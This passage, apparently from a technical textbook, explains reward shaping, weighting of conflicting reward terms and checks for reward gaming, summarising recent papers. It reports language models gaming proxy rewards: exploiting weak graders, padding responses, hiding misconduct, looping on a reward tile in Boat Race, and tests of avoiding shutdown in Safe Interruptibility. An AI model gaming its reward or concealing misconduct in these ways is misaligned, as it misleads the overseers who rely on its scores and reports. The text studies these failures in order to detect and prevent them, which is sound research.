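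Harder tasks exposed another weakness. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, compared several such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and this bonus can itself distort behaviour by encouraging risky moves. None of the existing methods that preserve the optimal policy did better than the plain bonus:

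- With the fading method, scores rose at first, then dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.
- Another method lets the agent keep its bonuses until the end of the attempt and then subtracts them all at once. To offset discounting, it has to multiply the total by 1/γ^(N−1), where N is the length of the attempt. For 1,000 moves and γ = 0.99, that is a factor of about 23,000. The agents never scored a point.
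- Subtracting each bonus one move later avoided this explosion, but it also largely cancelled the encouragement to explore, and scores were lower than with the plain bonus.

Forbes and colleagues instead adjust the bonus only when it would make an action look better or worse than it is under the game's own points. One version of their method outperformed the plain bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038). The method doesn't contradict the 1999 result, because it uses estimates of the original reward, which a potential function doesn't need. However, its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the evidence comes from one game.

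### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies doesn't limit how long training takes to find one. A potential that rewards moving away from the goal is still valid, and it can delay learning for a very long time. Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaw in the original reward. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earned more reward than finishing the race, and this kind of shaping would have left the difference unchanged.

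Müller and Kudenko found that even an ideal potential can fail to help if the agent's initial estimates are wrong. They studied Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The ideal potential of a state is the best return obtainable from it. With this potential, the best action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less.

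If all estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent tries them all. If they start at −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. On a 25 × 25 grid, neither starting value led to a good policy within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but not very steadily, and a value 0.01 away from 0 worked best.

In general, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) × the initial estimate. Large neural networks make the initial estimates difficult to set, so the researchers shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the attempt. The right shift is:

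b = (1 − γ) × initial estimate − usual reward per move

For a task with a penalty of 1 per move and estimates starting at 0, b is 1, which cancels the penalty. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only when b matched this formula. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 per move, the agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1 gave the best policies.

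As a side effect, the shift rewards the agent for ending an attempt in any way, including by running out of time. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, it lowers every potential except the one at the end by 20, so ending adds about 20 to the reward. In some runs in the grid with a penalty per move, the agent got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an attempt. Step penalties that make quitting attractive cause a related problem, but here the optimal policy is still correct and the agent just takes too long to find it.

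Small improvements can also earn negative rewards. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.80 to 0.85 earns 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.035, even though the agent moves closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids this kind of error entirely. They use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step forward raises the potential enough to earn a positive reward.

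### When a model writes the shaping reward

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task, and researchers have begun to get that knowledge from language and vision models. How much harm a model's mistakes can do depends heavily on whether it supplies a potential or a free-form bonus.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed a vision model pairs of images from a simulated robot-arm task and asked which was closer to the goal. They trained a second model on the answers and used its score as the potential. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so they capped the potential at 0.9. If it were above 1, the agent would lose more potential on the final move to the goal than it gained in reward.

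The vision models had 8 and 16 billion parameters and weren't very accurate. Across seven tasks, they were right on 47.7% to 75.3% of the pairs where they stated a preference, while always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks with the weaker labels, the vision model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever order the images were in.

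Even so, the potential-based agents learned faster than agents without shaping on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, and slightly faster on the other two. Adding the same kind of learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of those five tasks and did worse than no shaping on the two with poor labels.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. When every label was wrong, the agents started slowly but still learned to open the door, and eventually did better than agents trained without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential made the agents explore more.

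However, getting a detail wrong can easily break the guarantee. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They use the score as a potential and argue that it can be wrong in every state without changing the optimal policy.

That is true while the subgoal stays the same. When the agent completes a subgoal, their formula adds the old subgoal's potential for the new state, but on the next move it subtracts the new subgoal's potential. If those potentials are 1 and 0, the agent keeps the added reward, which makes it an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal. Using the new subgoal's potential on arrival would fix this.

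In a numerical check on a three-state task, Hounwanou and colleagues give the end state a nonzero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy has a shaped value of 0.71. If the end state's potential were zero instead, the value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The optimal policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, but other potentials would change it. In the same task, a potential of −10 at the end state and 0 elsewhere gives the route to the goal a return of −7.2, which is worse than the −1 from never leaving the start.

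Wang and colleagues tested free-form bonuses, which have no guarantee. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to code a reward function from a description of the task. In one condition, they used its first attempt. In another, they trained an agent briefly, reported the results and any suspected faults to the model, and let it revise the code up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

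| Task (% success) | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

The first shaping functions helped on the three hardest tasks and hurt on the other three, where agents were already learning without shaping. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps in any direction added up to a full point. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The researchers call this *reward flooding*. Other functions used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on information that the simulator didn't provide, and a few gave bonuses too small to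 matter.

Results depended heavily on which function the model wrote. When the researchers trained agents on five different functions for DoorKey-8×8, with five random starts each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. The result from one agent trained on one generated function is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works.

The gains from revision are less impressive than the table suggests, because the revising model also got a list of common mistakes that the first-attempt model did not. Without that list or any diagnosis, the revising model scored only 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. The researchers then provided the list and a complete description of the simulator in both conditions, and tested three models on the two tasks. Revision raised Claude Opus 5 from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor but lowered Haiku from 52.1%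 to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit probably comes from telling the model about typical errors before it writes anything.

Automatic diagnosis caused errors too. The system warned of reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Simulated walking robots have no success signal, so the system always recorded their success rate as 0 and the warning appeared after every trial. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained this way reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same number of attempts without shaping.

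### Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

Language models that solve long maths problems are also rewarded rarely, because a check of the final answer can't show which step went wrong. A common remedy is to have a second model judge each step and reward the good ones. This brings back the loop between A and B in a different form. The model can't return to an earlier state, because its text only grows, but it can keep adding steps to earn more reward.

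Suppose each step judged correct earns 0.2 and a right final answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 2, but a wrong solution with twelve true but pointless steps earns 2.4, so training favours the wrong solution.

In the potential-based version, Φ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the text so far will lead to a right answer, and the reward for each step is the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 for the prompt, rises to 0.9 after a good first step, and falls to 0.2 after an error. The final answer is wrong. Without discounting, the rewards for the two steps are +0.4 and −0.7, and the reward for ending the response is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The total is −0.5, which is the reward for the final answer (0) minus the potential of the prompt (0.5), so padding the response with extra steps doesn't change it.

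But every response to the same prompt loses the same 0.5. In GRPO-style training, where all the tokens in a response share one advantage, that constant cancels out and the step rewards have no effect. They can matter only if the training method gives different steps different credit.

One way to do that is to credit each step only with its own reward, which here would encourage the good first step and discourage the error. This works well if the judge's estimates are accurate. If they aren't, the theorem no longer helps, because it applies to the total reward from each point onwards, not to single steps. A model rewarded only for the next change in the estimate can gain by writing whatever raises it, even if it makes no real progress.

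Leaving out the final reset to zero causes a similar problem, because a wrong solution that the judge rates at 0.95 keeps that score. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the update strengthens the most convincing one.

Some developers might drop the final check and train on the step scores alone. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) uses "reward shaping" only for rewards added to a task reward that stays in place. Step scores used alone replace the task reward, so the theorem does not apply because the training signal no longer contains the original objective.

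### A checklist for a proposed shaping term

1. **Look for loops.** List the short cycles an agent could repeat, including adding steps to a text, and calculate the discounted bonus for each. If any cycle pays more than zero, the agent may prefer it to the goal.
2. **Use the potential-based form where possible.** Write the term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with the same γ as in training. A plain difference, Φ(s') − Φ(s), still pays for loops when γ is below 1.
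3. **Check every ending.** Set the potential to zero for success, failure, quitting and time limits.
4. **Check what else the potential depends on.** If it depends on the action, the agent must add it back before choosing. If it changes with time or with the current subgoal, each move must subtract exactly the potential that the previous move added.
5. **Check the size.** Keep the potential below the reward for reaching the goal, and compare the first shaped rewards with the agent's initial estimates.
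6. **Plan for bonuses that have no potential-based form.** Fade them out, and continue training long enough afterwards to see whether performance holds.
7. **Compare with no shaping.** Train both versions for the same number of attempts, counting any used to design the bonus, with several random starts. Judge them by the original reward alone, because a shaped score can rise while the agent walks in circles.
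8. **Question the original reward.** Describe the behaviour that would maximise it and ask whether anyone would want that. Shaping can't repair a bad goal, and good shaping may help the agent reach it sooner.

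## Combining reward terms that conflict

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but designers add most other terms because they want a different policy, such as one that writes shorter answers, uses less power or stays close to the original model. They usually combine the terms in a weighted sum. The effect of each weight depends on how much its term varies between the responses in a group, so the term with the largest weight does not necessarily have the most influence.

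### How a small weight can reverse a choice

Suppose a language model can answer a maths problem in two ways. A 4,000-token answer is right 80% of the time, and a 500-token answer is right 60% of the time. A right answer earns 1, and the designer subtracts w for every 1,000 tokens. The average rewards are:

Long answer: 0.8 − 4w

Short answer: 0.6 − 0.5w

The long answer's reward is 0.8 − 4w and the short answer's is 0.6 − 0.5w, so they are equal when w is about 0.057. At a weight of 0.05, the long answer earns more (0.600 versus 0.575). At 0.06, the short one does (0.570 versus 0.560). Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.06 therefore lowers accuracy on this problem by 20 percentage points.

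The break-even weight is the gain in accuracy divided by the extra tokens (in thousands), so it varies by problem. If the long answer raises accuracy only from 93% to 95%, the break-even weight is about 0.006, and even a small penalty will shorten the answer, as the designer probably wants. But a hard problem might need 16,000 tokens to raise accuracy from 5% to 30%. The break-even weight is then about 0.016, so a weight of 0.05 would remove the long answer even though it is six times as likely to be right.

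*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a uniform penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those in AIME. A more targeted penalty cut the average answer from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of average accuracy.

The training method can also magnify a small weight. Suppose four answers to a hard problem are all wrong and have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a length penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the advantages run from +0.015 to −0.015, so the update is very weak. If the method divides by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Length then affects the update as strongly as correctness does in other groups, and the update mainly makes short wrong answers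 more likely.

### A length limit that kept accuracy

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest length penalty, which gives a reward of 0 to any answer over a limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then tested it with a limit of 32,000, which left room for long answers.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
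|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

The average answer shrank by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy didn't fall on any of the five tests. However, the comparison is with the model before this training, so the accuracy figures combine any harm from shorter answers with the benefit of hundreds of steps of maths practice.

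Under ordinary GRPO, the same limit made accuracy on AIME keep falling as the answers got shorter. Early in training, all 16 answers scored 0 on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long. The researchers replaced problems whose answers all received the same reward. They also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, and relaxed the cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability. That cap had often limited words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a new line of reasoning.

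After Liu, Dong and colleagues made these changes, more elaborate length penalties only moved the model along the same trade-off between length and accuracy. The trade-off was harder to avoid with a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers became 54% shorter while its accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers attribute this to training problems that were too easy for that model.

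A length penalty can also rank an overlong response below a wrong answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. It uses this penalty because about 10% of responses were repeating themselves excessively. But a model about to exceed the limit then scores better by guessing than by continuing to work.

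### A penalty for moving away from the original model

The term that pulls a model back toward an earlier copy of itself, the *reference model*, is also part of the weighted sum. If the current policy gives a response probability π and the reference model gives it π_ref, the cost of that response is:

β × ln(π / π_ref)

The average of ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, so this term is called the KL penalty, and β is its weight. The penalty is 2.3β for a response that has become ten times as likely and 6.9β for one that has become a thousand times as likely.

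At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so reward minus cost must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives:

π = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the response's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

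For example, suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and earns 2 more than every other response. Its odds are multiplied by exp(2/β):

| KL weight β | Factor applied to the odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 74.9% |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 leaves the response rare, but halving it again makes it the model's usual answer. If the response is a hack that fools the reward model, a β of 1 keeps its probability below 1%. A brilliant solution with the same reference probability and reward would be equally rare, because the formula doesn't distinguish real quality from a scoring error. The penalty also does little about faults the reference model already has. For example, a hack with a reference probability of 20% and a reward lead of 2 reaches 65% even at a β of 1.

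### Gradient regularisation

Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty when training with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows learning. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement. The proposal is based on the idea that many hacks depend on exact details, such as a format that happens to confuse a judge, so a small change to the model's weights would lose much of the reward.

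The size of the gradient measures how sensitive the reward is to small changes in the policy's weights. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of its squared size from the training objective, so training favours policies with low sensitivity, regardless of how far they are from the reference model. Estimating the extra term involves computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again. This raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

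The experiments compared the methods on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using two sizes of Qwen 2.5. One reward combined a check of the answer with a check of its format. The other was a score from a small language model that was given the correct answer.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
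| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no regularisation, the smaller model's judge scores rose sharply, but its real accuracy peaked early. Its responses filled up with extra brackets and HTML tags. The larger model eventually got almost nothing right.

In the rule-based runs, two reward terms conflicted even though both were hard to cheat. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on the format check, which was easier to satisfy, at the expense of accuracy. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

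Ackermann and colleagues also tested an older technique, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current one. In theory, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so four rounds at a β of 1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.25. But on a summarisation task, no single β did as well as the resets. Resetting raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, though it made no real difference to another model's. The formula for the optimum therefore doesn't reliably predict the result of a real training run.

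Gradient regularisation has so far worked on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, but language models choose between separate tokens. The researchers also warn that the method could favour broad reward errors over sharp ones. A reward model that overrates almost every long answer might be an example, because small changes to the weights would leave that bonus in place.

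### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may know how much of something is acceptable without knowing what weight would achieve it. *Constrained* training asks for the limit and finds the weight automatically. After each batch, the weight changes by:

new w = w + η × (average cost − limit)

The weight can't go below 0, and η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the weight as a learned price for violating the constraint. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rule to limit a vehicle's average power use, and an engineer can set that limit more easily than a weight.

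Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use it to control the length of answers, with cost measured as a fraction of the budget. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, the current weight is 0.100 and η is 0.01. If the answers in a batch average 3,000 tokens, they are 50% over budget:

new w = 0.100 + 0.01 × (3,000/2,000 − 1) = 0.105

If the next batch averages 1,600 tokens, the weight falls by 0.002, to 0.103. When answers stay within budget long enough, the weight reaches 0 and training uses only the task reward.

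**The weight can oscillate because it adds up past violations.** If answers are 50% over budget for 100 batches, the weight rises by 0.5. It peaks just as the average length comes down to the budget, so the penalty keeps pushing the answers shorter. Undoing the rise would take 250 batches at 20% under budget. By then the penalty may be too weak, in which case the answers grow again and the cycle repeats. One remedy, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to let the weight also depend on the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which deals with walking robots, also identifies a slow response as a possible cause of violations during learning.

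The form of the penalty also matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried penalising every answer by (length − budget)/budget, which is negative for short answers, and the model's answers collapsed into extremely short, useless text early in training. Subtracting the budget changes every answer's penalty by the same amount, so it cancels out when answers are compared within a group, and the penalty always favours the shortest answer. Training was stable when they set the penalty to 0 for every answer within the budget.

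They also cap the weight. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, a correct answer of the maximum length gets a length penalty of 1 before weighting, so at any weight above 1 it would score below a short wrong answer.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the method cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while average accuracy on four tests fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Accuracy fell more on the hardest test, AIME, from 38.8% to 34.8%. The limit applied to the training problems and didn't carry over exactly to the test problems, where answers still averaged more than 2,000 tokens. Reducing the budget to 1,000 tokens lowered the average answer to 1,643 tokens and average accuracy to 47.1%.

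Length and accuracy still conflict under a constraint. If training settles, it does so at some weight that a designer could in principle have guessed and used from the start. A constraint is useful because people can discuss a limit of 2,000 tokens more sensibly than a weight of 0.057. If they know how much an error matters relative to length but have no limit in mind, a fixed weight is the more direct choice.

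### Rewards with many criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one prompt, each worth a number of points. A language model, the grader, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for advising a check-up. A response that omits only the dose earns 7/10. If the response also invents a side effect and no criterion covers invented claims, it still earns 7/10.

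A rubric-based reward can fail because the grader applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and compared the graders with a panel of three leading models that played no part in training. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

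**Errors by the grader.** Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the grader had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Training favours whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so a grader that is wrong about one criterion in five before training can be wrong about most of the apparent progress.

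Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's name when the criterion asked for the name and the reason. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting compound criteria into single facts might prevent some of these errors, but the researchers didn't test that.

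**Gaps in the criteria.** The researchers then asked the panel to compare the model trained with the strong medical grader against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

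One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. A rubric can easily list facts to include, but it can't cover every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

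This evidence is correlational. The researchers ran each set-up only once and didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria. Their judges are also language models, which may share blind spots with the graders. The strong grader's model kept improving on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, but this is only limited reassurance because, by the researchers' count, 76% of the weight in HealthBench also rewards presence.

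Some proposed remedies address one problem more than the other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. That may make a particular grading error harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study grading errors directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They build known biases into a grader so that they can identify when a model begins to exploit each one.

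### Hidden terms in a reward model

A preference reward model also combines many considerations into one score, but no one writes down the weights, so researchers have to infer them by changing one feature of a response and seeing how the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models this way, four of them close to the best available.

To test for length bias, researchers had a language model pad correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

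All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. They also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. This could undo a designer's attempt to encourage honesty about uncertainty. For example, if the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for admitting doubt and the reward model subtracts 0.5 for the same words, admitting doubt still lowers the total reward by 0.2.

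The reward models were also biased towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The researchers reduced some of these biases without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, took the average difference as a direction, and removed that direction from the model's activity before it calculated a score. This reduced the biases for length and doubt, and a bias in some models towards answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models barely changed, from 70.1% before to between 69.3% and 70.1% after.

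Removing the direction for agreement with the user didn't work, because it also made the reward models less likely to agree when the user was right. A user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, and the method is likely to fail in the same way for any bias that overlaps with a useful signal. Adding a second reward term for disagreement would have the same drawback.

### Scoring conflicting aims separately

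A designer can sometimes avoid the weighted sum by asking for two outputs and scoring each separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model received a request for a *confession*, a report on which instructions applied, whether the answer followed them, and what was uncertain. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the answer's reward.

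A small example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 and failing honestly earns 0. An accurate confession earns 0.5, and admitting to cheating costs 1. If one sum covers everything, the totals are:

Cheat and hide it: 1

Cheat and admit it: 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5

Training then favours hiding misconduct. If the confession is scored separately and an admission carries no penalty, admitting misconduct earns 0.5 and hiding it earns 0, so training favours admitting it. But an answer that cheats still scores higher than one that fails honestly. The separate score makes misconduct easier to see without making it less rewarding, which OpenAI lists as a limitation.

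In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that the sentences didn't meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how much of its misconduct the model failed to confess. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion about the instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

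OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest over the same period, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI argues that describing what happened is easier than inventing a false account that convinces the judge. That may not hold for more capable models or longer training, and OpenAI calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept. The separation is also incomplete because both outputs come from the same weights, so an update for one can change the other.

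The method requires a second output to score. Correctness and length are properties of the same answer, so a designer who cares about both still has to weight one against the other or set a limit.

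## Checking whether a system games its reward

A system's reward can rise because the system is getting better at its task, or only because it is getting better at satisfying the test used to compute the reward. To tell which, a designer needs a second measure of the intended outcome that isn't used in training. For code, this could be a fuller set of tests than the one that computes the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls, the system is probably gaming its reward.

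Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran this check on a 14-billion-parameter coding model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They based the training reward on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and the second measure on a complete set. The model's pass rate rose to 86% on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Someone watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop at step 100.

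Early in training, the two measures often agree because a high proxy reward usually goes with better work. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual responses that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where a high proxy reward no longer reliably indicates better work.

The second measure has to stay independent of training decisions. A designer who uses this hidden score to pick the best of fifty checkpoints, or who adjusts the reward until the hidden score improves, gradually turns it into another target and needs a third set of tests for the final judgement.

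### Language models in small grid worlds

AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, has a second measure built in. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted its nine environments to text so that language models could play them. In five of them, the *observed* reward differs from a *hidden* score for what the designer wanted:

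- **Absent Supervisor:** a short route to the goal crosses a penalised square, but the penalty shows up in the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.
- **Boat Race:** the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction.
- **Tomato Watering:** the agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.
- **Safe Interruptibility:** a tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and the agent shouldn't avoid or disable it.
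- **Sokoban:** the agent has to push a box to reach the goal and should avoid moves that it can't undo.

The other four environments test whether an agent copes with hazards or changed conditions, and there the observed reward is also the intended measure.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models that had not been trained on the puzzles, over 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. Each cell gives the observed reward, then the hidden score.

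| Observed / hidden | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
| Boat Race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |
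| Sokoban | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |

In Absent Supervisor, every model's observed reward was 13 to 17 points above its hidden score. The gap shows only that the short, obvious route scores better on the visible measure, not that the models were reward hacking. All four took that route whether or not the supervisor was present, so they weren't taking advantage of its absence. They also had no information about the reward to act on, because the prompts showed the grid, identified the agent's symbol and listed the four moves, but gave no goal or reward figures.

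The models did well on three of the four environments with a single score. The exception was Distributional Shift, which moves the obstacles. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12 there, partly because it sometimes misjudged which column it was in and walked into lava.

### The two-cell loop

In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead.

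Subtracting one score from the other would miss this failure, because GPT-5-mini's hidden score (12.66) was higher than its observed reward (9.43). The two scores use different scales, so each needs to be compared with what a good run earns. GPT-5-mini got 39% of the observed reward that the Qwen model's laps earned, but only 26% of the hidden score.

The observed reward can hardly distinguish the loop from a lap. Suppose a lap has eight squares, four of them arrow tiles, and that entering an arrow tile correctly earns 3 while every move costs 1:

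One lap: 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves

The loop: 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves, or 4 points in eight moves

The two strategies should earn the same observed reward, and the study's results come close to that. Larger models that later learned the loop through training earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0, while the Qwen model's laps earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of about 48.

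### Did the models just not know the goal?

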